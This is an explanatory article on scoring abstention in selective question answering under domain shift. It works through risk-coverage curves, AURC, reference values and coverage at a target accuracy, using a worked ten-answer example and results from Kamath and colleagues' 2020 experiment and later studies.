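# Scoring abstention in question answering under domain shift: risk-coverage curves, coverage at a target accuracy, AUROC and calibration error

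## Selective question answering and why a new domain makes it harder

In selective question answering, a system may decline to answer. It produces an answer and a confidence score for each question, and shows the user the answer only if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it abstains. In the Stanford master's thesis *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, Kamath (2020) traces the idea to a character recogniser that Chow described in 1957, which rejected inputs too ambiguous to classify.

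Accuracy alone is a poor score for such a system, because the system could avoid all mistakes by never answering. Researchers therefore commonly use four scores that also account for which questions the system answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the error rate over every share of questions the system could answer. Coverage at a target accuracy is the largest share of questions the system can answer while maintaining a given accuracy, such as 80%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy. The four scores can rank the same abstention methods differently, especially when the underlying model becomes less accurate, which usually happens when questions differ from its training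 data.

### Answers, scores and thresholds

Formally, the system receives a question and returns an answer together with a confidence score c. Given a threshold γ, it shows the answer if c ≥ γ and abstains if c < γ. Take a test set of N questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, write C for the number of right answers among those the system shows and E for the number of wrong ones. Then:

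- coverage = (C + E) / N, the share of questions the system answers;
- risk = E / (C + E), the share of wrong answers among the questions answered;
- selective accuracy = C / (C + E), which is one minus risk.

Base accuracy, a, is the share of the N questions the model would get right if it answered all of them. If the threshold is low enough that the model answers every question, coverage is 100% and selective accuracy equals a. A model that answers nothing has zero coverage and undefined risk, because the risk formula divides zero by zero.

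Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so coverage falls or stays the same. Selective accuracy usually rises, but it falls whenever the removed answers are right more often than the remaining ones.

Base accuracy depends only on the answering model. Changing the confidence score changes which answers the user sees, but not the answers themselves. Even the best possible confidence score, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one, leaves the wrong answers at the bottom of the ranking, where a low enough threshold will admit them.

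A small invented case makes this concrete. Suppose a system has answered ten questions, and someone has graded the answers and sorted them by confidence:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

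In this example, which we call the ten-answer list, six answers are right, so base accuracy is 60%. A threshold of 0.80 accepts the first five answers, one of which is wrong, and withholds the right answers at ranks 6 and 8. The ranking is decent, but no threshold separates all the right answers from the wrong ones, because the wrong answer at rank 3, with a confidence of 0.90, ranks above some right ones.

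### Abstaining is different from spotting an unanswerable question

In selective question answering, a model should abstain when its own answer would be wrong, even if a person or another system would answer correctly. A stronger model should therefore abstain less often on the same questions. But even a strong model should decline questions that nobody could answer, such as those that rest on a false premise or ask for information the passage does not contain.

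Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) set up the problem of abstention in a new domain in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They also tested whether skill at this task carries over to detecting unanswerable questions, and the reverse, using SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that includes questions its passages do not answer. Their abstention methods detected these questions poorly, scoring 53.1% and 54.0% even with the threshold that maximised the score, while a baseline that always gave the majority verdict scored 48.9%. Training the question answering model on unanswerable questions also left its abstention performance almost unchanged. Their explanation is that the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 look very much like the answerable ones, whereas questions from a new domain look unfamiliar and the model still gets a fair number of them right.

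Current work still makes this distinction. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, covers several reasons to withhold an answer, including missing information and false premises. Terven and colleagues contrast it with their own test, in which every question has a reference answer and the only doubt is whether the model can produce it.

### The 2020 experiment

In this literature, a domain is a source of questions with its own subject matter, style and way of pairing questions with texts. Kamath and colleagues treated each of six public datasets as a domain. All six are extractive, meaning the model must pick out a stretch of a given passage as its answer, and all the questions they used were answerable. They trained BERT-base, a 2018 Google language model, on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on SQuAD and the other five datasets.

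The datasets differ a good deal, according to the descriptions in Kamath's thesis. The table below gives lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words). Its last column is the mean of the accuracy on SQuAD and the accuracy on the other dataset, which is the base accuracy on an even mixture of the two.

| Dataset | Passages | Questions | Average passage length | Base accuracy | Base accuracy mixed with SQuAD |
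|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | crowdworkers who saw the passage | 137 | 80.95% | – |
| TriviaQA | web snippets from Bing | trivia and quiz-league sites | 784 | 48.43% | 64.7% |
| HotpotQA | two linked Wikipedia paragraphs | crowdworkers asked for multi-step questions | 232 | 44.88% | 62.9% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | real Google searches | 153 | 42.78% | 61.9% |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | crowdworkers who saw only headline and summary | 599 | 40.45% | 60.7% |
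| SearchQA | web snippets from Google | the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 749 | 17.98% | 49.5% |

Grading was by exact match: an answer counted as right only if it matched a reference answer.

Each test set contained 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one other dataset, the unknown domain. The mixture imitates a deployed system whose users only sometimes ask the kind of question it was trained on. Kamath and colleagues also allowed the developer a sample of 2,000 questions from a different new domain, the known domain, to represent out-of-domain questions that a developer can foresee. There were five possible unknown domains, each paired with the other four as known domains, and the main results average over all 20 pairings. Average base accuracy on the mixed test sets is about 59.9%, close to that of the ten-answer list.

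They compared three ways of getting a confidence score:

- MaxProb takes the probability that the model assigns to its own top answer.
- Test-time dropout runs the model 30 times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and uses either the mean probability of the answer or how little that probability varies.
- The calibrator is a separate model, here a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), that predicts whether the answer is right from the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities.

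The main version of the calibrator was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from the known domain, with another 400 of each for tuning. None of this data came from the unknown domain. At 80% accuracy, the calibrator answered 56% of questions, compared with 48% for MaxProb. It also improved on MaxProb in area under the risk-coverage curve.

Kamath and colleagues also tried using the known-domain sample to train the question answering model itself. Adding 2,000 SearchQA questions to the training data raised accuracy on SearchQA from 17.98% to 59.80%, and on TriviaQA, which also uses web snippets, from 48.43% to 56.58%. Accuracy on HotpotQA and NewsQA hardly changed. Extra training data therefore helps much less on an unforeseen domain than on the domain it comes from.

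### What goes wrong in a new domain

The most obvious effect of a new domain is that the model gets fewer answers right. On SQuAD, the model answered four in five questions correctly, so a confidence score only had to identify the one in five it got wrong. On SearchQA, more than four in five answers were wrong. No abstention rule can correct wrong answers, so in an extreme case almost no answers are worth showing.

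*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives an example from a related task, labelling names in financial text. It reports that, on text like the training data, keeping only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut the share with a labelling error from 34.3% to below 2%. On the text least like the training data, none of the confidence signals picked out a usefully large error-free subset. About 95% of those sentences had an error, so even a perfect ranking could have isolated only the remaining 5%.

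However, a system should not abstain on everything unfamiliar. Rejecting every TriviaQA question in the 2020 mixture would have discarded roughly 1,940 right answers out of 4,000. Kamath and colleagues make this point to distinguish their problem from outlier detection, the task of recognising inputs from a different distribution. A useful confidence score must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones within the new domain, as well as generally higher in the domain where right answers are common.

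MaxProb values fall on out-of-domain questions, but not far enough. Among answers with a MaxProb of 0.6, about 80% were right when the question came from SQuAD and about 45% when it came from a new domain. A single threshold treats these answers alike, so in a mixed test set the system answers too many out-of-domain questions relative to in-domain ones. It cannot use a separate threshold for each domain because test questions come without domain labels.

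### Where confidence scores come from now

BERT's accuracies are of historical interest but don't indicate what a 2026 language model gets right. The way to obtain confidence has also changed. An extractive model divides its probability among the possible spans of one passage, so each candidate answer has its own probability. A current language model generates its answer token by token, and it can word the same answer in many ways, each with a different probability.

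In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) compare the substitutes by cost and the model access they require. The cheapest is to ask the model for its confidence in words or as a percentage, which works through any commercial interface at about the price of the answer itself. Another approach that needs only text is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree, often after grouping answers that mean the same thing. Sampling k answers costs about k times as much as generating one. A developer who can see token probabilities can get a score from them in a single run. With access to the network's internal activations, a developer can also train a small classifier on them, usually called a probe, to predict whether the answer is right.

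Each approach has many variants. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use agreement among samples and 4 use stated confidence. Sixteen of them need access to the model's internals, which rules them out for many commercial models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two agreement-based methods did best overall, but the results depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

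Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect but probably the least trustworthy. Lin and colleagues describe a tendency towards high, round numbers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the same in five small Qwen2.5 models. Asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. When scores are bunched that tightly, a threshold can do little to separate answers worth giving from those to withhold. The order of the scores also changed with the form of the question. Among a percentage, a choice of five verbal labels and a decision to answer or pass, the highest rank correlation between any two was 0.247, where 1 would mean the same order. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent, but a result for "the model's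 confidence" means little without the method used to obtain it.

Terven and colleagues ran a more recent experiment that closely resembles the 2020 one. Their answering model, Qwen3-14B, answers questions without a passage to consult. To get a confidence score, called P(True), they asked the same model whether its proposed answer was true and compared how strongly it predicted "True" and "False" as the next word. They then used a simple curve, fitted on 500 TriviaQA questions, to convert this score into a probability that the answer was right. They also trained a selector, much like the calibrator, by fine-tuning a copy of the model on 8,000 graded answers to predict which were right. Unlike the calibrator's training data, these answers included none from a second domain.

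They then applied everything unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions from Natural Questions. With the threshold at 0.65, at least 65% of the answers that passed the P(True) filter should have been right. Their accuracy was 77% on TriviaQA but 37% on NQ-Open, under exact-match grading that rejects some valid answers. The selector did better on NQ-Open, at 54%, but still fell short of 65%.

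## The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives a system one coverage and one risk. On the ten-answer list, a threshold of 0.80 gives 50% coverage and 20% risk, while a threshold of 0.60 gives 80% coverage and 25% risk. One abstention method may beat another at the stricter threshold and lose to it at the looser one, so researchers plot risk against coverage for every possible threshold. This plot is the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes it in one number.

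### Building the curve

To draw the curve, sort the answers from most to least confident. Accept the first answer and note the error rate, then accept the second and note the error rate among the two, and carry on until no answers are left. After k of n answers, coverage is k/n and risk is the number of wrong answers among the top k, divided by k. For the ten-answer list, this gives:

| Answers accepted (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
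|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Wrong so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.286 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.400 |

The curve jumps at each wrong answer and falls gradually through each run of correct ones. The jumps get smaller as coverage increases, because each new answer is a smaller share of those accepted. The error at rank 3 raises risk by 33 percentage points, and the error at rank 10 raises it by less than 7. With thousands of questions, most of the curve looks smooth, but the far left stays jagged because only a few answers determine the error rate there.

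The right-hand end of the curve is the same for every confidence score, because risk at full coverage is one minus base accuracy. A better score can reduce risk only at partial coverage.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A model that is 95% confident in all its right answers and 94% confident in all its wrong ones would have a perfect curve, although its stated confidence would be badly misleading.

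Researchers had studied how to trade coverage for accuracy since Chow's work in the 1950s. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk-coverage trade-off, but their curve differs from the one above. It has risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical one, and it marks a theoretical limit. It separates the combinations of risk and coverage that some learning algorithm could guarantee with a given amount of training data from those that none could. They studied the case where one of the candidate classifiers is perfectly accurate. If there are finitely many candidates, a system can then guarantee zero risk by rejecting every input on which the classifiers that fit the training data disagree. They point out that this optimal rule is not a threshold on a confidence score.

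The curve in current use shows only what one confidence score achieved on one test set, not what another score might have achieved.

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) introduced the area under the risk-coverage curve as a score, in work on image classifiers. By 2024 it was the most common measure that covers all thresholds, according to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024).

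### From the curve to one number

AURC is the average of the n risks on the curve:

AURC = (1/n) × the sum, from k = 1 to n, of (wrong answers among the top k) / k

For the ten-answer list, the risks in the table add up to 2.219, so AURC is about 0.222. A lower AURC is better. Kamath and colleagues multiply the area by 100 and label it AUC, so the list would score 22.2 on their scale. Traub and colleagues multiply it by 1,000.

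The AURC of 22.2% is the expected error rate among accepted answers if the number to accept, out of the ten, is drawn at random from 1 to 10. No real system chooses its coverage this way. An operator usually has a narrow range of coverages in mind, but AURC gives the error rate at 1% coverage the same weight as the error rate at 80%.

### What one error costs

The formula can be rearranged to show how much each error contributes. A wrong answer at rank i is among the top k for every k from i to n, and it adds 1/k to each of those risks. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

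(1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n),

which is roughly ln(n/i)/n when n is large and i is not very close to 1. In the ten-answer list, the error at rank 3 contributes 0.143, the error at rank 7 contributes 0.048, and the errors at ranks 9 and 10 contribute 0.021 and 0.010. Almost two-thirds of the area comes from a single answer.

Improvements near the top of the ranking also lower AURC more. Swapping the wrong answer at rank 3 with the right answer at rank 4 would lower it by 0.033, while the same kind of swap at ranks 7 and 8 would lower it by only 0.014.

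The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. With 8,000 questions, as in each mixed test set of the 2020 experiment, a wrong answer at the top rank adds 0.12 points to AURC on the percentage scale. A wrong answer at the middle rank adds 0.0087 points, about a fourteenth as much. An error adds more than the average over all ranks if it is among the most confident 37% of answers, and less otherwise.

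Traub and colleagues regard this weighting as a flaw. They compared two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and better AUROC but worse AURC. They trace the reversal to a few very confident errors. The first four of that method's 446 errors cause four sharp peaks in its curve before coverage reaches about 27%. They propose a modified area, AUGRC, in which the penalty for an error falls linearly with its rank.

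Whether heavy weight on confident errors is a flaw depends partly on the use. If an operator intends to show only the most confident tenth of answers, users will see only the errors in that tenth. But with 8,000 questions, slightly over half of what a top-ranked error adds to the area comes from thresholds at which the system answers 80 questions or fewer. Few operators would choose a system that abstains on 99% of questions, so the objection to this weighting is hard to dismiss for large test sets.

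### The random and best possible values

An AURC of 0.222 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the AURCs of other rankings of the same answers. Two reference values for this comparison depend only on the error rate r (one minus base accuracy).

If the confidence scores are random, the top k answers are a random sample of all the answers, so their expected error rate is r for every k. The curve is therefore flat on average, and the expected AURC is r, which is 0.4 for the ten-answer list.

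Now suppose the ranking is the best possible one, with every right answer above every wrong one. Risk stays at zero until the right answers run out, at coverage 1 − r. Every further answer is wrong. At a coverage c beyond that point, the right answers make up (1 − r)/c of those accepted, so risk is 1 − (1 − r)/c. The area under this part of the curve, from c = 1 − r to c = 1, is

best possible AURC = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

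The logarithm is negative, so the result is smaller than r. With an error rate of 0.4, the formula gives 0.094, while the exact value for ten answers is 0.113. The two differ because the formula treats the curve as continuous. With 8,000 answers, the difference is negligible.

The formula can be checked against the 2020 experiment, for which Kamath and colleagues report a best possible AURC of 9.64 on the percentage scale, averaged over their test sets. The formula requires only the base accuracies, so it can be applied to each of the five mixtures. The table also includes SQuAD and SearchQA on their own, as examples of high and low base accuracy.

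| Test set | Base accuracy | Best possible AURC | Random AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 81.0% | 1.94 | 19.1 |
| SQuAD and TriviaQA | 64.7% | 7.13 | 35.3 |
| SQuAD and HotpotQA | 62.9% | 7.93 | 37.1 |
| SQuAD and Natural Questions | 61.9% | 8.43 | 38.1 |
| SQuAD and NewsQA | 60.7% | 9.00 | 39.3 |
| SQuAD and SearchQA | 49.5% | 15.72 | 50.5 |
| Average of the five mixtures | 59.9% | 9.64 | 40.1 |
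| SearchQA alone | 18.0% | 51.17 | 82.0 |

The average matches the published figure when the formula is applied to each mixture before averaging. Putting the average base accuracy of 59.9% into the formula instead gives 9.39, which is too low, because the best possible value rises increasingly fast as accuracy falls. The SearchQA mixture alone raises the average considerably.

Both reference values rise when base accuracy falls. A random ranking has the overall error rate at every coverage, so its AURC rises by the same amount as that rate. A perfect ranking places every correct answer ahead of every error, so risk stays at zero until the correct answers run out. With fewer correct answers, risk starts to climb at a lower coverage and reaches a higher value at full coverage.

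A perfect ranking on SearchQA alone would have an AURC of 51.2, far worse than the 19.1 of a random ranking on SQuAD alone. An AURC of 20 would be worse than chance on SQuAD and unattainable on SearchQA. Comparing AURC across domains therefore mostly compares base accuracies, unless the comparison also accounts for reference values such as these. The simplest attempt to do this is excess AURC (E-AURC), which subtracts the best possible value.

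### The 2020 results on this scale

The confidence scores that Kamath and colleagues tested on the SQuAD-trained model all rank the same kind of answers from the same test sets, so their AURCs can be compared directly. The row for random scores comes from the formula, and the other rows are Kamath and colleagues' results.

| Confidence score | AURC |
|---|---|
| Best possible ranking | 9.64 |
| Calibrator with dropout features | 17.31 |
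| Calibrator with dropout features, trained on SQuAD only | 17.84 |
| Test-time dropout, mean probability | 18.35 |
| Calibrator | 18.47 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.27 |
| MaxProb | 20.54 |
| Test-time dropout, variance | 28.13 |
| Random scores | about 40.1 |

MaxProb, which uses only the model's own probability, closes about 64% of the gap between a random ranking and the best possible one, and the calibrator closes about 71%. The calibrator's further gain of 2.07 points is real but modest by comparison. Even the best method in the table is 7.67 points above the best possible value, which Kamath and colleagues caution may not be realistic to reach.

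The mean probability under dropout scores about as well as the plain calibrator, but it needs 30 runs of the model for each question. Adding dropout features to the calibrator improves its score by 1.16 points, but also requires the 30 runs.

Kamath and colleagues also removed inputs from the calibrator to see which mattered. Removing all five model probabilities raised AURC from 18.47 to 26.41. Removing passage length raised it to 19.79, erasing most of the calibrator's improvement over MaxProb. Passage length differs greatly between the datasets, so it probably helps the calibrator distinguish familiar passages from unfamiliar ones. Removing only the top probability, which MaxProb relies on, raised AURC to just 18.61, presumably because the other four carry much of the same information.

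AURC is harder to interpret when the answering model changes as well. Adding the known-domain sample to the model's training data lowered the AURC of MaxProb by 0.93 points, from 20.54 to 19.61. But the retrained model also got more answers right, which lowered its best possible AURC by 0.81 points, from 9.64 to 8.83. Most of the gain therefore seems to reflect better answers, with little change in how well MaxProb ranked them.

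The same thing happened on a larger scale when Kamath and colleagues used training questions from the test domain. MaxProb on a retrained model reached an AURC of 16.35, better than the 17.87 of a calibrator trained on the same data. The accuracies they report imply that base accuracy on the mixtures rose from about 60% to 67% and the best possible AURC fell to about 6.2. Users benefit from both higher accuracy and better ranking of answers by confidence. Either one can lower AURC, so AURC alone doesn't show which occurred.

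### Estimating the area from a sample

A test set is a sample of the questions a system might receive, so the AURC measured on it is an estimate of the population AURC, the value over all such questions. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the population value. It is the average error over all questions, with the error on each question multiplied by −ln q, where q is the share of questions on which the system would be more confident than on that one.

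This is the rank-based weight from earlier, with a proportion in place of a rank. An error 1% of the way down the confidence ranking has a weight of 4.6, an error at the median has 0.69, and the weight falls towards zero for the least confident answers. The weights average 1, so if errors were spread evenly over the ranking, AURC would equal the error rate. This is another way to derive the AURC of a random ranking.

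Zhou and colleagues examine two estimators: the usual average over k, and a version in which an error at rank i contributes ln((n+1)/i)/n instead of the sum of fractions. The logarithmic version is always somewhat lower, giving 0.205 rather than 0.222 for the ten-answer list. Both approach the population value as the sample grows. Their error shrinks in proportion to the square root of ln(n)/n, slightly slower than the square root of 1/n for a plain error rate.

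Both estimators are biased in small samples. They understate the weight of the most confident answers and overstate the weight of the least confident ones. The population weight grows without limit towards the top of the ranking, but the top answer in a sample of ten can have a weight of no more than 2.93.

Zhou and colleagues tested the estimators by splitting the test sets of several image datasets and a set of Amazon reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples, then comparing the batch estimates with the value for the whole test set. Both estimators moved closer to that value as the batches grew. SELE, an earlier lower bound on AURC proposed as easier to optimise, stayed too low and did not reliably improve.

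Because AURC is a weighted average of errors, developers can also train models on it if they replace the right-or-wrong error with a smooth loss. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10 this way and got an AURC of 7.06 on the percentage scale, compared with 7.92 with the ordinary loss. On the harder CIFAR-100, the difference was smaller, 10.56 against 10.79. Zhou and colleagues leave the question of how the estimators behave under domain shift to future work. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, connects AURC and other weighted training losses to calibration error.

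### Ties and interpolation

The average over k assumes that confidence puts the answers in a definite order. Galil and El-Yaniv's formula in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* explicitly requires n different confidence values. Language models that state their confidence as a round number often violate this requirement by giving several answers the same value.

Suppose the top three answers in the ten-answer list, two right and one wrong, all had a confidence of 0.90. Their order then depends on the sorting routine, and AURC is 0.222 if the wrong answer comes third but 0.372 if it comes first. A program that keeps tied answers in the order of the data file may produce either figure, or one in between.

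A fairer method is to shuffle the tied answers many times and average the results, which gives 0.289. Another is to accept tied answers only as a group, as a real threshold would, and assign the group's final error rate to each member. This also gives 0.289 here, but the two methods can differ when the tie is further down the list.

Some researchers use the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points of the curve with straight lines and measures the area beneath them. On the ten-answer list, this gives an area of 0.202 from 10% to 100% coverage. The choice of method hardly matters with thousands of distinct scores, but it can matter a great deal with only a few. The curve has no points below the coverage of the most confident group, so the area there is left out unless the researcher decides how to fill in the curve.

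*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses the trapezoidal rule to compute AURC for six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. It tests them on two scientific benchmarks, SciFact, where the system judges whether evidence supports a claim, and PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical abstracts. The language model breaks each claim or question into conditions, and a separate, smaller model checks these against the evidence. The verdict and the confidence score both come from those checks, so AURC here describes the whole pipeline rather than the language model's own confidence.

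On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 39.5% to 40.5% and AURC from 0.221 to 0.228. The lowest possible AURC at those accuracies, which requires a perfect ranking of the answers, is between 0.229 and 0.238. Every reported value is below that range, so the calculation must have left out part of the area.

In one control experiment, Abdaljalil and colleagues used a version of the pipeline that could not abstain, and every SciFact answer was wrong. Risk was therefore 100% at every coverage, and its average over k would be exactly 1, but they report areas of 0.843 with GPT-5.2 and 0.833 with Mistral Large. The trapezoidal rule would give these values if the curve began at about 16% coverage, probably because that share of claims tied for the highest confidence.

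The SciFact results have another weakness. A version that checked nothing and defaulted to a non-committal verdict scored 100%, which implies that "not enough information" was the correct label for every claim in the test set. If so, systems only had to recognise that no verdict was justified.

PubMedQA has a mix of labels, and there the models differ more:

| Model | Accuracy | AURC | Risk at full coverage | Risk at 90% coverage | Risk at 80% coverage |
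|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 56.0% | 0.389 | 0.440 | 0.451 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5% | 0.411 | 0.515 | 0.542 | 0.560 |
| DeepSeek | 44.0% | 0.444 | 0.560 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.0% | 0.429 | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.619 |
| Mistral Large | 37.5% | 0.443 | 0.625 | 0.651 | 0.663 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 0.464 | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.656 |

AURC broadly follows accuracy, as expected from the reference values, except that Llama has a lower AURC than DeepSeek despite getting fewer answers right. All six AURCs are below the corresponding model's overall error rate. This doesn't establish that the confidence scores rank answers better than chance, as it normally would, because a missing stretch at the left of the curve would also lower the area.

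For all six models that Abdaljalil and colleagues tested, the error rate on PubMedQA was higher at 90% and 80% coverage than at full coverage. This conflicts with their conclusion that abstention sharply reduces error. With GPT-4o-mini, withholding the least confident fifth of the answers raised the error rate from 51.5% to 56.0%. The answers the pipeline withheld first were right more often than the ones it kept.

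## Coverage at a target accuracy

Coverage at a target accuracy (Cov@Acc) is the largest coverage at which selective accuracy is at least a target t. Operators often require a minimum accuracy, such as 80% of the answers users see, and want to know how many questions the system can answer while meeting that requirement. Some papers state the target as a risk limit instead, so coverage at 20% risk is the same score as coverage at 80% accuracy.

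Computing coverage at a target accuracy t means sorting the answers from most to least confident and finding the largest k for which at least a share t of the top k answers are right. In the ten-answer list, five of the top six answers are right, which is 83%, and no larger group from the top reaches 80%, so coverage at 80% accuracy is 60%. The largest group that meets a 90% target is the top two answers, so coverage at 90% accuracy is 20%.

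At 60% coverage, a person or another system has to handle the other 40% of questions. The right target accuracy depends on the user. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) studied systems that answer questions about images, with a focus on users with visual impairments, who often cannot check an answer themselves. They report coverage at risks from 1% to 20% because tolerance for error varies so much between uses.

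### Largest coverage or first failure

Selective accuracy can fall below the target and then recover as coverage increases. The ten-answer list fails the 80% target at three and four answers and meets it again at five. A researcher who takes the largest coverage that meets the target reports 60%, while one who stops at the first failure reports 20%.

Most papers take the largest coverage that keeps the risk within the limit. Kamath and colleagues describe their score as the maximum possible coverage for a desired risk level, and Whitehead and colleagues also use the maximum. *Knowing When to Answer* (Tran, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for it, the maximum coverage over all thresholds whose risk is within the limit. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) refers to the "largest consecutive subset"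 of questions that a system can answer within the limit. This probably means the longest stretch from the top of the ranking with an acceptable overall risk, which is the same as the maximum coverage, but it could also mean the stretch that ends where the risk first exceeds the limit.

The largest coverage that meets the target is closer to what users experience. A system with its threshold at rank 6 shows all six answers, and their accuracy is 83% regardless of the accuracy at rank 3. Stopping at the first failure makes the score depend on a few answers. With an 80% target, an error in any of the first four positions brings accuracy below the target and stops the count. If each of those answers has a 95% chance of being right, this happens about 19% of the time. With a 99% target, a single error anywhere in the first 99 positions stops the count.

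However, the largest coverage that meets the target can be high even when the model's most confident answers are mostly wrong. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which DeepSeek-R1 was right 85.3% of the time when it answered everything, 55.1% of the time on its most confident 30% of answers, and 11.3% of the time on its most confident 10%. With an 80% target, its largest coverage is 100%, but accuracy first falls below the target somewhere below 10% coverage. An operator who saw only the 100% might raise the confidence threshold for extra safety and get much less accurate answers.

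### The ceiling on coverage

Base accuracy limits this score even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose a model gets aN of N questions right, and the system answers cN of them with a selective accuracy of at least t. Then at least tcN of the answers shown are right. The system cannot show more right answers than the model produced, so tcN ≤ aN, and therefore

c ≤ a/t.

The limit matters only when a is below t, since coverage cannot exceed 100%. A system with the best possible ranking reaches the limit by showing every right answer and then adding wrong ones until selective accuracy falls to t. In the ten-answer list, the limit for an 80% target is 0.6/0.8 = 75%. Because the system can't show half an answer, the highest coverage it could reach is 70%, with six right answers and one wrong one.

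The 2020 experiment confirms the formula. Average base accuracy on the mixed test sets was 59.93%, which gives ceilings of 74.91% for the 80% target and 66.59% for the 90% target. Kamath and colleagues report best possible coverages of 74.92% and 66.59%. Because the ceiling is proportional to a, averaging the base accuracies first gives the same result as averaging the ceilings, which was not true of the best possible AURC.

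For individual mixtures, the coverage ceiling at 80% accuracy ranges from 80.9% with TriviaQA to 61.8% with SearchQA. On SearchQA alone, it would be 22.5%. A new domain can therefore cut coverage sharply even if the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

### The 2020 results at 80% and 90% accuracy

The table gives the coverages that Kamath and colleagues report for the SQuAD-trained model. The calibrator in the last row uses only the lengths of the passage and the answer as inputs.

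| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible ranking | 74.92% | 66.59% |
| Calibrator with dropout features | 59.99% | 34.99% |
| Calibrator with dropout features, trained on SQuAD only | 58.35% | 34.27% |
| Test-time dropout, mean probability | 57.49% | 29.55% |
| Calibrator | 56.06% | 29.42% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.67% | 26.68% |
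| MaxProb | 48.23% | 21.07% |
| Test-time dropout, variance | 24.50% | 15.40% |
| Calibrator without model probabilities | 24.57% | 0.08% |

The calibrator's coverage is 7.8 percentage points higher than MaxProb's at 80% accuracy and 8.4 points higher at 90%. On a test set of 8,000 questions, that is roughly 630 and 670 more questions answered. Training the calibrator on SQuAD alone accounts for most of the gain, adding 5.4 and 5.6 points. Including questions from a known second domain adds another 2.4 and 2.7.

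Dividing a coverage by its ceiling gives the share of the model's right answers that users see. This share is about 75% for the calibrator and 64% for MaxProb at 80% accuracy, and falls to 44% and 32% at 90%. When the target rises from 80% to 90%, a perfect ranking would lose only about eight points of coverage, but the calibrator loses almost 27 because it has to discard many right answers along with the wrong ones.

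Retraining the answering model on the known domain raised MaxProb's coverage to 51.75% at the lower accuracy target and 22.76% at the higher one. The maximum possible coverage also rose, to 76.80% and 68.26%. Using 2,000 labelled questions from a second domain to train the calibrator still gave higher coverage than using them to retrain the model, by 4.3 points at the lower target and 6.7 at the higher one.

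The methods in the last two rows of the table have almost the same coverage at 80% accuracy, but at 90% one answers 15.40% of questions and the other about six in 8,000. The method with lower coverage at 90% has the better AURC. A calibrator that uses only lengths can probably pick out passages that resemble SQuAD's, where the model is right 81% of the time. That would be enough to meet an 80% target but not a 90% one.

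### When coverage sticks at 100% or zero

If base accuracy is at or above the target, the system can answer every question, so coverage is 100% for any confidence score, even a random one. With an 80% target, this happens when the test set is SQuAD alone, where the model's accuracy is 80.95%, so the 100% coverage there is not evidence that MaxProb ranks answers well. On the mixed test sets, MaxProb's coverage drops to 48%, but even a perfect ranking would lose about 25 points.

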